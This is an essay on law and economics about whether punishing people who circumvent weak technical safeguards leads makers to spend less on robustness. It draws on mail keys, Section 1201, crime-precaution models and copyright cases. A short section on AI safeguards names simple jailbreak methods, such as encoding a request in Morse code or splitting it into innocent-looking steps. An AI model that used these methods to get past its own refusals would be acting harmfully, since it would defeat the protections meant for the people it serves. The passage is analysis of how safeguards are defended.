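# Does punishing people who break weak technical safeguards reduce the incentive to make them robust?

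## What does it mean for the law to back up a technical safeguard?

A technical safeguard is a feature meant to stop people from using, copying, entering or altering a product in unwanted ways. Examples include a padlock, the encryption on a film disc, and the training that makes a chatbot decline to explain how to build a bomb. When a safeguard is easy to defeat, a legislature can require a better one, or it can leave the safeguard as it is and make defeating it a crime. The worry is that makers who can rely on criminal penalties will spend less on safeguards.

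American mailboxes are an example. Letter carriers open street collection boxes, apartment-building panels and neighbourhood cluster boxes with a universal "arrow" key, so a thief with one can steal mail in bulk. CBS News reported in *Amid surging mail theft, post offices failing to secure universal keys* that arrow keys sell on the online black market for $1,000 to $7,000. Under a provision of the U.S. Code (2011) that goes back to 1909, anyone who steals or counterfeits a mail key, or holds one intending to misuse it, faces up to ten years in prison.

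The Postal Service chooses the lock, so it has to decide whether to improve it. Replacing all 9 million arrow locks would cost $2.6 billion in hardware alone, or about $290 a lock, according to Government Executive's *USPS says mail theft is getting worse* (2023). By May 2026 the agency had installed 47,000 electronic locks, equal to about half of one per cent of the 9 million, and planned tens of thousands more, according to its inspector general's post *The OIG's Fight Against Mail Theft* (2026). Much of the harm falls on other people. CBS News counted fewer than 60,000 mail theft complaints in 2018 and more than 250,000 in 2023. Robberies and assaults on postal employees rose from 224 in 2014 to 1,129 in 2023, and the postmaster general wrote that 82% of robberies targeted arrow keys.

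The facts don't really show that the Postal Service relied on the criminal statute instead of fixing its locks. The statute is more than a century old, so nobody can compare the agency's spending with and without it, and the $2.6 billion cost is enough on its own to explain the delay. Poor control of the keys is also part of the problem. *Follow Up to U.S. Postal Service's and U.S. Postal Inspection Service's Response* (2026), a May audit by USPS OIG, found many of the same failures to track and secure keys that earlier audits had found. And a ten-year sentence deters only if somebody makes arrests, but the number of postal inspectors fell from 2,914 in 2015 to about 2,300 in 2022.

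Robustness is how much skill, time and money it takes to defeat a safeguard. In a 2000 article reprinted in the textbook chapter *Technological Counterparts to Copyright*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain wrote that a simple software patch might break an old copy-protection scheme, while a new generation of hardware could force the owner to take a soldering iron to the circuit board. Circumvention is getting around a safeguard without the permission of whoever set it. The definition has to mention permission because the carrier and the thief may open the same box with the same key. A legal backstop is a law that punishes circumvention, or the making or sharing of tools for it. Crowding out is a fall in the maker's own spending on robustness caused by the backstop.

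### What a backstop punishes, and who enforces it

Two American statutes come up often in this subject. Section 1201, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, bans circumventing controls on copyrighted works and trading in tools for doing so. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, punishes several kinds of conduct involving unauthorised access to computers.

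The most obvious thing to punish is the break-in or decryption itself, but the people who do it may be numerous and hard to find, so many laws also target the tools. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, Section 1201 forbids anyone to make or sell a device or service if its main purpose is circumvention, it has little other commercial use, or the seller markets it for circumvention. For controls on copying, as opposed to controls on access, Section 1201 bans only the tools and leaves the act to ordinary copyright law. The CFAA has a tool offence too. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023) lists trafficking in passwords among the statute's seven categories of prohibited conduct. *Situating legal protections for technological measures in the broader legal landscape* (Dusollier, 2002) surveyed laws on pay television and found that many countries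 banned pirate descramblers, while Japan and French-speaking Belgium banned only the act of descrambling.

Whether the law bans circumvention tools matters for robustness because one skilled person can write a program that lets thousands of unskilled people through. Once that program exists, getting past the safeguard takes only as much effort as finding the program. A ban on tools, where it works, keeps the program hard to find.

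Laws that back up a safeguard can also restrict publishing an explanation of its flaws. Dusollier reports that the Dutch supreme court held it unlawful to publish a method of tampering with a descrambler to avoid the normal fee. Section 1201 has no separate offence of publishing, but how researchers publish can affect whether they qualify for its exemption for good-faith encryption research. One factor is whether they spread their findings in a way that advances knowledge or in a way that helps infringers.

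Makers without a suitable statute sometimes try to use other laws instead. Proven Industries, a Florida lockmaker, boasted that its $130 trailer lock could survive anything. Trevor McNally, who defeats locks on YouTube, opened it with a strip of aluminium from a drinks can, and in 2025 the company sued him for defamation, copyright infringement and false advertising, among other things. According to VICE's *This Lock Company Tried Suing a Guy for Picking Its Lock*, the company's lawyer admitted at a hearing that an employee had reproduced the trick, and the defence asked whether the employee had considered that fixing the lock might be better than suing. The judge refused a preliminary injunction in June (*Proven Industries, Inc. v. Trevor McNally*, U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), and the case soon ended in dismissal. One case proves little about lockmakers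 in general, but shoppers could watch the video and buy a different lock, and a law against publishing flaws would have taken that pressure off the company.

Backstops also differ in who enforces them. Anyone injured by a violation of Section 1201 can sue, and can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act or device instead of proving the actual loss. Prosecutors can bring charges only if the offender acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private gain. A first offence carries up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. The CFAA began as a purely criminal law, and Congress added private suits in 1994, according to EFF's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*. Outside copyright, German companies have used unfair-competition law against sellers of programs that defeat the hardware keys protecting software. Dusollier notes that such law normally applies only to a competitor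 or a free-rider in business, so it would not cover a hobbyist who gives the program away.

Whether legal protection crowds out technical protection depends on who pays for enforcement. A maker that sues has to pay its lawyers, and might compare their fees with the price of a stronger safeguard. When the state prosecutes, taxpayers pay for the maker's protection.

### Duties on the maker

The alternative is a developer duty, a law that requires the maker to build an adequate safeguard or makes the maker pay when it fails. A backstop deters attackers, while a developer duty gives makers a reason to build safeguards that are harder to break. A legislature can use both, and *Technological Counterparts to Copyright* presents them as two ways for law to bolster technology. Mandates are useful against leaks from badly protected machines, since a film that leaks from one machine can then circulate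 unprotected on every other.

Section 1201 happens to contain an example of each. Most of it is backstop, and it expressly declines to make electronics companies design their products to respond to any particular copy control. But Congress made an exception for video cassette recorders. From eighteen months after the Act passed, a company could sell an ordinary VHS recorder in the United States only if the machine responded to a certain copy-control signal, either by declining to record or by producing a visibly degraded copy. (The duty fell on the recorder makers, and the benefit went mostly to film studios.)

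AI law so far tends to impose mild duties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the European Union's AI Act, which sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and incident reporting. A duty to disclose safeguards is weaker than a duty to build them, because a developer can meet the disclosure duty by honestly describing a poor safeguard.

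### Three safeguards in AI systems

Refusal training teaches an AI model to decline requests that its developer considers harmful. Developers train the model towards answers that human raters prefer. They also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. An input that gets the model to comply anyway is called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks have been as simple as putting the request into Morse code or splitting it into innocent-looking steps.

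A usage filter is a separate system that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it and blocks what is forbidden. It can catch a harmful answer that the model's training failed to prevent. It needs extra computing power, so a developer that wants strong filtering has to pay for that power as long as the product runs.

An output watermark is a signal placed in AI-generated text, images, audio or video so that its origin can be detected. In text it is usually a slight bias in word choice, and in images a faint pattern across the pixels. The watermark doesn't restrict what people can make, and they can often remove it by editing the content, or forge it.

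All three have let some attacks through. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, could get past the safeguards of models from that period about half the time, although developers' reported figures had been improving. Developers therefore combine safeguards, so that a filter may stop what refusal training lets through.

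### One claim with three meanings

This report tests the claim that punishing people who break weak safeguards makes things worse, because the makers come to rely on the law and neglect the safeguard. "Worse" could mean that the makers spend less on robustness, that more attacks succeed, or that people other than the makers suffer more harm. People often confuse these outcomes, but one can occur without the others.

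A law can crowd out a maker's spending on security and still reduce the number of successful attacks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to open a certain lock, of whom 700 are casual thieves and 300 are professionals. Three in ten attempts succeed, which makes 300 thefts. A new law then deters all the casual thieves and none of the professionals. The maker sees fewer attacks and spends less on security, so half of all attempts now succeed. With only 300 attempts, that makes 150 thefts, half as many as before.

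Total harm could rise or fall. Suppose a casual thief takes $100 worth of goods. If a professional takes $300 worth, total losses fall from $48,000 to $45,000. If a professional takes $500 worth, total losses rise from $66,000 to $75,000, even though the number of thefts halves. How much of the harm outsiders bear depends on the maker's loss share, which is the part of the harm from a successful attack that the maker itself bears.

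A rise in successful attacks isn't by itself evidence that a law crowds out spending on safeguards, because attackers may simply have improved. Mail theft complaints, for example, more than quadrupled in five years under a statute that was already old. Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence that circumventing AI safeguards is getting cheaper relative to building and maintaining them, so jailbreaks could increase even if developers spend more on safeguards each year. Testing whether a law reduces this spending requires measuring it directly.

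Defenders of legal backstops can also accept that crowding out occurs. No lock is perfect, and past some point each further improvement costs a lot and stops few additional thieves. *Technological Counterparts to Copyright* describes copy protection as an arms race in which the lock-pickers improve along with the locks, and observes that even the keenest advocates of technical controls accept a role for law behind them. One such advocate, Mark Stefik of the research laboratory Xerox PARC, argued in a 1997 article that different works need different levels of security. The most valuable might get a system that erases its contents when it detects tampering, while a simple password would be enough to keep non-experts out of others. Most homes similarly rely on a modest front-door lock backed by a law against burglary.

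On this view, a maker that spends less once the law is in place may be acting sensibly, since the money it saves was buying very little. Government Executive reported that even the inspector general, a persistent critic of how the Postal Service handles its keys, agreed in 2023 that replacing every arrow lock could be unfeasible. Enforcing the law also costs money. The Postal Inspection Service, which has many duties besides arrow key cases, received $584 million in 2023. The hardware for new locks would cost about four and a half times that amount.

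The strength of this defence depends heavily on whether the law can reach the attackers. A thief with an arrow key has to turn up at the mailbox, but someone attacking software can do it from another country under a false name. It also depends on who benefits from spending less on the lock. The maker keeps the savings, while the public pays for the police and the remaining thefts fall largely on the people whose cheques were in the box. If the maker bears only a small share of the losses, relying on the law can be cheaper for the maker even when a better lock would cost everyone less overall.

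## When would punishing attackers lead defenders to spend less?

A maker that bears the losses from break-ins has an incentive to strengthen its safeguard, and a law that deters attackers reduces that incentive. A small model helps show how large the reduction is and what it depends on.

### One maker, one decision

Suppose a maker spends r million dollars a year on robustness and faces A attempts a year. Each attempt succeeds with probability q(r), which falls as spending rises, and each success costs the maker L million dollars. The maker chooses r to make its total cost as small as possible:

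A · L · q(r) + r

Here A · L · q(r) is the maker's expected loss from successful attacks, and r is what the maker spends to prevent them. A law against circumvention lowers A by deterring some people who would otherwise have tried.

In this example, attackers make 1,000 attempts, each success causes a loss of $0.1 million, and the chance that an attempt succeeds is q = e^(−r), where r is the maker's spending in millions of dollars. Each extra million spent prevents about 63% of the remaining successes. Another dollar of spending prevents more than a dollar of loss while the remaining losses exceed $1 million, so the maker stops when they fall to $1 million. At that point, it has spent ln(100) million dollars, or about $4.6 million, and 10 attacks succeed.

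If a law halves the number of attempts, the maker still stops spending when its remaining losses reach $1 million, which means 10 successful attacks, but it reaches that point after spending about $3.9 million instead of $4.6 million. If it had still spent $4.6 million, only 5 attacks would have succeeded. The cut in spending therefore cancels the law's whole effect on break-ins, and the only benefit left is the $0.7 million the maker saves.

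Lower spending by the maker may cancel only part of the benefit of punishment. Suppose the success rate is q = 1/(1 + r), where r is spending in millions of dollars. The first million halves the success rate, but the ninth cuts it by only a tenth, so the maker can cut the last few million without letting in many more attackers. When attempts halve, this maker reduces its spending from $9 million to about $6.1 million, and successes fall from 100 to about 71, compared with 50 if spending had stayed the same.

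The maker's cut in spending can also outweigh the drop in attempts, so that more attacks succeed. Suppose that closing every flaw in a product would cost $10 million, that a smaller sum closes a proportionate share of them, and that an attack works only if two particular flaws are both open. If the maker spends r million dollars, each attempt succeeds with probability q = (1 − r/10)². The maker spends $9.5 million when it faces 1,000 attempts a year, leaving 5% of the flaws open. If punishment cuts the attempts to 500, the maker spends $9 million and leaves 10% open, which quadruples each attempt's chance of success. The average number of successful attacks then doubles from 2.5 a year to 5.

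These cases differ only in k, the proportional rate at which extra spending reduces successful attacks (k = −q′/q). At the maker's best level of spending, the number of successful attacks is 1/(L · k). The law lowers spending, so successful attacks fall if k is higher at lower spending and rise if k is lower there. Predicting a real law's effect would require knowing how k changes with spending on the real safeguard, and makers themselves seldom know this precisely.

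Economists who study burglary have reached similar results. In *"Inferiority" Complex?*, Guha (2015) modeled crime prevention as an output with two inputs, policing and private security spending. More policing always helps if private spending doesn't change. But people spend less on security when they see more police, and Guha showed that criminals' chance of success rises with policing if and only if policing is an "inferior input".

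An inferior input is one that a producer uses less of as it produces more, with prices unchanged. *A production function with an inferior input* gives the car industry as a possible example, since it expanded while using more robots and fewer workers. Similarly, a shop that could buy patrols and locks at fixed prices might rely mostly on patrols for modest protection. For the protection of a bank vault, it might buy steel doors and need fewer patrols than before, which would make policing an inferior input. Guha's result concerns the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the number of successful crimes could still fall if enough criminals gave up.

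Vásquez (2022), in *A Theory of Crime and Vigilance*, found that higher penalties increase crime when potential victims spend more on vigilance than they expect to lose. Harsher penalties drive some criminals out, so victims become less careful and the remaining criminals succeed more often. This result doesn't carry over to every model. The maker with 10 successes above meets the condition, since it spends over four times what it loses, but halving attempts leaves its number of successes unchanged.

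In *Private Protection and Public Policing*, Hickey, Mongrain and colleagues (2015) noticed that more policing could in principle make robbery more rewarding, but they called this backfire case "not realistically relevant" and assumed it away. That may be right for houses, since few owners would remove their locks because of an extra patrol car. It's less obviously right for software, where a company can leave a whole class of flaws unrepaired without anyone outside noticing.

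### How much of the loss the maker bears

So far L has been the full harm from a successful attack. Often the maker bears only part of that harm (its loss share), and customers or strangers bear the rest. Suppose each successful attack still causes $100,000 of harm, but the maker bears only a tenth of it. The table uses each formula above to compare this maker with one that bears all the harm, when a law cuts attempts from 1,000 to 500.

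| Formula for q | Maker's loss per success | Spending before and after the law | Successes before and after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−r) | $100,000 | $4.6m, then $3.9m | 10, then 10 |
| e^(−r) | $10,000 | $2.3m, then $1.6m | 100, then 100 |
| 1/(1 + r) | $100,000 | $9.0m, then $6.1m | 100, then 71 |
| 1/(1 + r) | $10,000 | $2.2m, then $1.2m | 316, then 224 |
| (1 − r/10)² | $100,000 | $9.5m, then $9.0m | 2.5, then 5 |
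| (1 − r/10)² | $10,000 | $5.0m, then nothing | 250, then 500 |

Who pays for a break-in can affect the number of successful attacks far more than how many people try one. With q = e^(−r), cutting the maker's share of the losses to a tenth of its previous level multiplies successful attacks by ten, while halving the number of attempts leaves the number of successful attacks unchanged.

A low loss share also limits crowding out, because a maker that spends little on robustness has little to cut. If the maker bears only a hundredth of the loss, each success costs it $1,000, and under q = e^(−r) even the first dollar spent on robustness only breaks even. The maker therefore spends nothing, and all 1,000 attacks succeed. A law that halves attempts then also halves successes, since there is no spending for the maker to reduce in response. Crowding out is therefore most dangerous for the customers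 of a maker that bears enough of the loss to spend something on robustness, but little enough that it will save money at their expense.

### When the law makes robustness worth more

In everything above, law and robustness are substitutes, so more of one lowers the value of adding the other. They can also be complements, with more of one raising that value, when a stronger safeguard makes the attacker easier to catch.

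In a simple example, 1,000 would-be attackers stand to gain amounts spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 from breaking in. Anyone who keeps trying long enough succeeds, and each attacker's time costs $10 an hour. In this case, robustness deters people only by making the attack take longer. An extra hour adds $10 to the cost of attacking, which deters the 10 people whose gains no longer cover it.

Suppose a law now makes the risk of arrest grow with the time an attack takes, so that each hour carries an expected penalty of $40 (for example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $40,000 fine). This raises the attacker's total cost per hour from $10 to $50, and an extra hour of robustness deters 50 people instead of 10. If each successful attack costs the maker $100,000, the extra hour saves it $5 million instead of $1 million.

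Whether the law raises or lowers the maker's spending depends on how much each hour of delay costs to build. Suppose it costs $3 million. Without the law, the maker builds no delay. With the law, it builds 20 hours for $60 million, at which point an attack costs $1,000 and nobody attacks. But if an hour costs only $0.5 million, the maker builds 100 hours for $50 million without the law and stops everyone. With the law, it needs only 20 hours, for $10 million, so its spending falls by $40 million.

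A penalty that doesn't grow with time has no such effect. An expected penalty of $200 per attack, however long the attack takes, deters 200 people immediately, but an extra hour of robustness still deters only 10 more. So a long sentence doesn't make law and robustness complements unless somebody is watching and a stronger safeguard exposes the attacker for longer. Those conditions fit a thief sawing at a bicycle lock in the street, but not someone who buys a product, takes it home and works on it in private for a month.

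Hickey and colleagues describe the same contrast in home security. Window bars work whether or not the police come, while an alarm works by summoning them and is nearly useless if they stay away. In April 2015, for example, police dismissed the alarm during a jewel robbery at London's Hatton Garden. LoJack, a hidden tracker that lets police follow a stolen car, also depends on them. Better policing therefore makes alarms more effective and bars less necessary.

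But an alarm also becomes less necessary when better policing reduces burglary. Hickey and colleagues call two kinds of protection gross complements if, at a given crime rate, more policing makes private protection more worth buying, and net complements if this remains true after the crime rate has fallen. An alarm can be a gross complement to policing without being a net one. Compatibly with this, Guha (2013), in *Guns and crime revisited*, found that more policing reduces spending on guns, which are most useful where police are absent, and increases spending on burglar alarms unless the returns to extra security diminish very sharply. In that model, more policing also leads people to carry more cash if their protection works like an alarm, and less if it works like a gun. For a maker, the equivalent of carrying more cash would be putting something more valuable behind the safeguard.

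The evidence on households and businesses leans towards private security being a substitute for public policing. Hickey and colleagues cite Tomas Philipson and Richard Posner, who found that the proportion of homes with burglar alarms dropped significantly when public anti-crime activity improved, even though alarms are the textbook complement. Mongrain (2024), in *Public Policing and Private Security*, used a period of British budget cuts to study how private security employment responds to the number of officers on visible patrol. More police meant fewer private security workers of every type, although in wealthier and more unequal areas the two rose together.

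These studies are about the number of police, and creating a new offence is a much weaker deterrent than adding officers. They are also about people who buy protection for themselves, rather than makers who build safeguards for others. They make it plausible that punishing attackers would lead makers to spend less on safeguards, but they don't show how much less.

In one model of computer security, punishing attackers doesn't make defenders stop defending. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025) models attackers and defenders who adjust their behaviour over time according to what benefits them. Without enforcement, both attack and defence persist. With even a small chance of being caught and penalised, attackers stop attacking while defenders keep defending. However, defenders in this model choose only whether to defend, so the model doesn't cover how much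 they spend.

### Protection that sends the thief next door

All this assumes that defenders were spending a sensible amount before the law arrived. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, gives reasons to doubt that. His model has thieves and householders but no public law enforcement, so it is useful for assessing spending before the law but can't show how householders would respond to a harsher penalty.

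Shavell separates three effects of a precaution. Iron bars on a window may persuade a thief to try another house (diversion). They may also slow down a thief who does enter, so that he takes less (theft reduction). And if every house has bars, theft becomes less profitable, so thieves do less of it (deterrence). A householder deciding alone counts diversion and theft reduction, since both help him. He ignores deterrence, because barring one house among thousands doesn't noticeably change how profitable theft is.

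How much householders spend on a precaution depends partly on whether thieves can see it. A safe inside a house doesn't divert thieves to other houses, because they learn of it only after breaking in. Householders therefore spend less on hidden precautions than on visible ones, and less on hidden ones than they would all choose if they could agree on a common level. They may spend too little on visible precautions because they ignore deterrence, or too much because each is trying to make their house a less attractive target than the neighbours'. In Shavell's equilibrium they all buy the same bars, so no thieves are diverted.

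Software has some of each. Attackers often learn how robust a system is only by attacking it, which makes its security more like the safe and suggests that makers underspend even without a law. But professional attackers do compare targets. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker who chooses the organisation with the highest expected value, given the size of the prize and the chance of getting it. Each organisation's spending then diverts attacks to the others, so the private return to defence exceeds the return to society. If a law crowds out such spending, society loses less than the fall in the budget suggests.

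Diverting crime to other victims isn't always wasteful, however. Mikos (2006), in *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime*, pointed out that people who would suffer most from a crime tend to take the most precautions against it. A thief who avoids a house with a guard dog and robs the one next door may therefore do less harm. For technical safeguards, this argument depends on the maker's share of the loss. Makers protect what matters to them, so if most of the harm from a break-in falls on others, a maker's spending is a poor guide to where the harm would be worst.

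Other work includes public enforcement. In *Blaming the Victim*, Ben-Shahar and Harel (1995) argued that victims' precautions may "substitute or complement" the government's efforts, and that the two are hard to coordinate because victims' incentives usually differ from society's. They proposed a lighter sentence for the offender when the victim was careless. According to Hickey and colleagues, though, Ben-Shahar and Harel acknowledged complements but left them out of the analysis, as did most of the theoretical literature. The regularity with which the theory predicts crowding out should therefore be treated a little warily, since many of the models assume from the start that precautions and enforcement are substitutes.

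Hylton (1996), in *Optimal Law Enforcement and Victim Precaution*, showed that once victims' own precautions are taken into account, the best penalty for intentional offences is lower than a natural benchmark, the victim's harm plus the state's cost of enforcement. So harm that victims could have prevented cheaply isn't a good reason for a legislature to keep lengthening sentences when safeguards are weak. But the result is about how heavy the penalty should be, and doesn't support having no penalty.

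### What these models leave out

Makers often don't know what flaws their products have, although the model above assumes they know exactly how each dollar they spend changes the chance of a break-in. They learn about flaws from attacks, their own testing, and reports from outsiders. A law that reduces attacks may therefore also reduce what makers learn, and a maker that sees no break-ins can wrongly conclude that its product is secure.

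Who finds a flaw first matters a good deal. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) models a contest between good hackers, who report flaws so they get fixed, and bad hackers, who exploit or sell them. Bad hackers generally gain more from finding a flaw. Under realistic conditions, they are more likely to find flaws first in a closed system, which is harder to examine, than in an open one. The paper isn't about criminal law, but a broad ban on circumvention also makes a system harder to examine, probably most of all for people who care about staying within the law. Such a ban could leave a product weaker even if the maker didn't cut its budget, which would be a different problem from crowding out.

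Reputation works in the opposite direction. If customers leave after a break-in, each one costs the maker more than the direct damage, so L goes up. Customers can leave only if they hear about the break-in and have another product to switch to. A law against attackers might also weaken this pressure if it lets the maker present its own failure as the work of a criminal nobody could have stopped. None of the models here includes that possibility, which could be important for makers whose sales depend on trust.

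The model also assumes that only the law can change the number of attempts. Attackers respond to robustness too, which gives a maker that knows this an extra reason to spend. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender of an AI system that commits to its spending before the attacker decides how hard to search for a way in. The defender can pay to find flaws before an attack, to repair the damage quickly afterwards, or both. The smallest budget that would deter the attacker entirely may not be the best one for the defender, who sometimes does best by funding neither. Faster repair can also shorten a break-in without making one less likely, so a total for "spending on robustness" may hide a shift from one kind of protection to the other.

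Another omission is the case where the company that makes the software isn't the victim of the attack. *Hackers, Users, Information Security* (Png, Tang and Wang, 2006) models a company that sells software, users who decide how carefully to patch it, and a hacker who attacks them. Tougher enforcement leads the hacker to put in less effort. Users then patch less, and more people buy the software because it is safer to own. Attacks directly harm the users, not the company. The company decides only the price, so enforcement can't reduce its security spending, but it gains customers from enforcement that taxpayers fund.

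Png and colleagues give two answers on whether enforcement makes users safer. In one formal proposition, they conclude that the rate of successful attacks falls as enforcement rises, but in their summary of results they list the effect as ambiguous. Their reasoning supports the second answer, because they argue that the net effect depends on whether the drop in hacking outweighs the drop in patching.

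When companies share responsibility for safety, a legal requirement on one may also lead another to do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. Without regulation, both invest in safety because they share revenue that rises with it. Suppose a regulator requires a minimum level of safety from the specialist only, set slightly below what the two would have reached together. The developer can then cut back, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The product ends up at the legal minimum, which is less safe than it would have been without the rule. Minimum standards for both companies can avoid this and leave both better off.

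*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a similar chain of companies and comes to a different conclusion. In its model, a minimum standard for the downstream firms changes nothing if it's below what they would do anyway, and a stricter one increases the upstream provider's investment. Neither paper is about punishing attackers, but both are relevant because the suspected mechanism is the same: a company invests less when the law makes someone else deal with the problem. They also show that two reasonable models of nearly the same situation can give different answers about whether this happens.

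### When is it efficient to spend less?

Suppose first that the maker bears all the harm. With q = e^(−r), its losses and spending together fall from about $5.6 million before the law to $4.9 million after. The number of break-ins doesn't change, so the law's benefit is the $0.7 million that the maker no longer spends on robustness and society can use for something else. The law is worth having if the police and courts cost less than that.

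Vollaard and Koning (2009), in *The effect of police on crime, disorder and victim precaution*, found in a large Dutch survey that where there were more police, there was less property and violent crime, and people took fewer precautions. They counted the drop in precautions as a benefit of policing that researchers had mostly ignored. Mikos reports estimates that Americans spend $160 billion to $300 billion a year on private precautions, more than the whole public law enforcement budget, and cites a separate estimate that they spend nearly $90 billion worth of time a year just locking doors and looking for keys. People would be better off if they could safely do less of this.

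Shavell's method of counting social costs further strengthens the case for spending less on precautions. He treats theft as a transfer, so the victim's loss and the thief's gain cancel out, leaving the precautions and the thief's wasted effort as the social costs. On that view, a safe that limits what thieves take is worth nothing to society unless it also discourages theft. This is a defensible way to think about stolen cash but a bad way to think about attacks that destroy things or hurt people, where no gain offsets the harm. Shavell notes that anyone who wants to count stolen property as a social cost should use the victims' collective goal instead.

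The argument for spending less on robustness weakens quickly when outsiders bear the losses. In the earlier example with q = e^(−r), the maker that bears a tenth of the harm spends $2.3 million without the law, 100 attacks succeed, and outsiders lose $9 million a year. The law saves this maker $0.7 million but doesn't reduce the outsiders' losses. Even without the law, spending another $2.3 million on robustness would cut successful attacks to 10 and total harm from $10 million to $1 million. The maker won't spend it, because its own losses would fall by only $0.9 million.

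For the product in which an attack needs two open flaws, the law leads the maker that bears a tenth of the harm to stop spending on robustness. That maker comes out $2.5 million ahead, even after paying its share of the losses from the extra break-ins, but outsiders' losses double from $22.5 million to $45 million. The problem wouldn't appear in the maker's accounts, because for the maker the law has only made the product cheaper to protect.

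The cost of enforcement also matters. Mikos cites the legal scholar Neal Katyal's suggestion that private firms can secure computer records for far less than it costs governments to identify, prosecute and punish cybercriminals. If Katyal is right, a firm that spends less on security because of a new computer crime law is replacing its own protection with public enforcement that costs more.

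## Must a safeguard be strong before the law protects it?

A law against circumvention has to define which safeguards it covers, and the definition affects how much makers spend on robustness. If the law covers every control, however weak, a maker can cut that spending and keep its legal protection. A maker that cuts too far loses protection if the law covers only adequate controls.

In the earlier model with q = e^(−r), a maker that bears the full loss cuts its spending from $4.6 million to $3.9 million when a law halves attempts, and 10 attacks succeed either way. Suppose the law instead covers only products on which the maker has spent at least $5.3 million. Qualifying would cost the maker about $5.55 million in spending and losses, slightly less than the $5.6 million it would bear with no legal protection. It would therefore qualify, and successful attacks would fall to about 2.5. If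 the minimum were $5.5 million, the maker would do better without the law's protection. It would spend $4.6 million, and 10 attacks would succeed.

A minimum standard also works on a maker that bears only a tenth of the loss. Setting the minimum at $3 million would raise the maker's spending from $2.3 million to $3 million and cut successful attacks from 100 to about 25. All this assumes that courts can tell how strong a safeguard is, and that attackers know which products the law covers. Most laws on circumvention set a much lower minimum.

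### The word "effectively" in Section 1201

Section 1201 protects a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Judge Sidney Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, quoted the statutory definition, under which the measure must, in the ordinary course of its operation, require "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password is information and decryption is a process, so both fit. The definition sets no minimum difficulty for getting in without authority. For copy controls, it's enough that the measure "prevents, restricts, or otherwise limits" the exercise of a copyright owner's right.

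The leading case is Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes, which a federal court in New York decided in 2000. Film studios sued people who had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The defendants argued that DVD encryption, with a key of only 40 bits, was too weak to effectively control anything. Judge Lewis Kaplan thought they had dropped this argument by the end of the trial, but called it "indefensible as a matter of law" anyway. He reasoned that nobody could play a DVD without the keys or lawfully get the keys without a licence, so the encryption met the legal definition of effective control whatever its strength.

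Kaplan also argued more generally that anyone who gets around a control has shown that it was ineffective in the everyday sense. If the statute covered only controls that were effective in that sense, it would protect the ones nobody could break and exclude the ones that needed legal protection. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2001.

That reasoning refutes the view that a control loses protection as soon as somebody breaks it. It doesn't address a middle position, that the law should protect a breakable control only if its maker did a decent job. Congress could have written that condition into Section 1201 and didn't, so Kaplan was probably right about the statute. But under his reading, a studio gets the same legal protection for a 40-bit cipher as for one that nobody can break.

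Section 1201 influences which type of control copyright owners choose, but not how strong a control they choose. The statute bans the act of circumvention only for access controls. Reese (2003), in *Will Merging Access Controls and Rights Controls Undermine the Structure of Anticircumvention Law?*, pointed out that a person who breaks an access control to make a lawful parody could therefore face damages for the circumvention, even though the parody does not infringe copyright.

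Reese expected owners to respond by preferring access controls, or "merged" systems that control both access and copying. Courts had so far given merged systems both kinds of protection, even when the aim was only to stop copying. Reese based this prediction on the structure of the statute rather than on data about what owners bought. Still, if owners choose controls partly for their legal protection, they might also notice that making a control stronger doesn't increase that protection.

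### The European wording

The EU's Copyright Directive of 2001 looks stricter. Under Article 6(3), a measure counts as effective when rightholders control the use of a work through encryption, scrambling, a copy control or something similar "which achieves the protection objective". Read literally, this wording could exclude a measure that everybody knows how to defeat.

In May 2007 the Helsinki District Court acquitted activists who had published a way to decrypt DVDs online and then reported themselves to the police to test the law. The court reasoned that the encryption no longer counted as effective under Finnish law, because people had been able to download decryption programs for free since 1999 and some operating systems came with one installed. The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2008, holding that the encryption did count as effective.

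The district court's reading would give makers a strong reason to repair a broken safeguard, since they would otherwise lose the law's protection. That might suit software that a company can update overnight, but it suits DVDs badly, because the studios couldn't replace the encryption without abandoning the players already in people's homes. Oddly, it would also let attackers make a circumvention program legal by giving it to enough people. The appeal court's reading avoids both problems, but it leaves the word "effective" with very little meaning.

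The EU's Court of Justice came close to the question in Nintendo v. PC Box (2014), a case about devices that let people run unofficial software on game consoles. It told national courts to compare the costs and effectiveness of different measures to find out whether Nintendo could have protected its games while blocking fewer lawful uses. It added that effectiveness need not be absolute. A court could use this comparison to refuse legal protection to a control that blocks too much, but it offers little basis for refusing protection to one that is too weak.

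### Unlocked doors, signs and bots

American courts do leave some controls unprotected. Lexmark, a printer company, put chips in its toner cartridges that had to exchange a code with the printer before the printer would run. Static Control sold chips that imitated Lexmark's, for use in other companies' cartridges. Lexmark argued that the exchange controlled access to the software inside the printer. In 2004 a federal appeals court disagreed, because anyone who bought a printer could read that software straight from its memory. The judges compared the chip to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front.

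The judges also wrote that a control needn't be "an impervious shield", so Lexmark would presumably have done better if it had put even weak encryption on the memory. The ruling requires a little more of makers than Reimerdes did. Attackers take the easiest way in, so a company that wants the law's help has to put a control on every route, though the controls can be weak.

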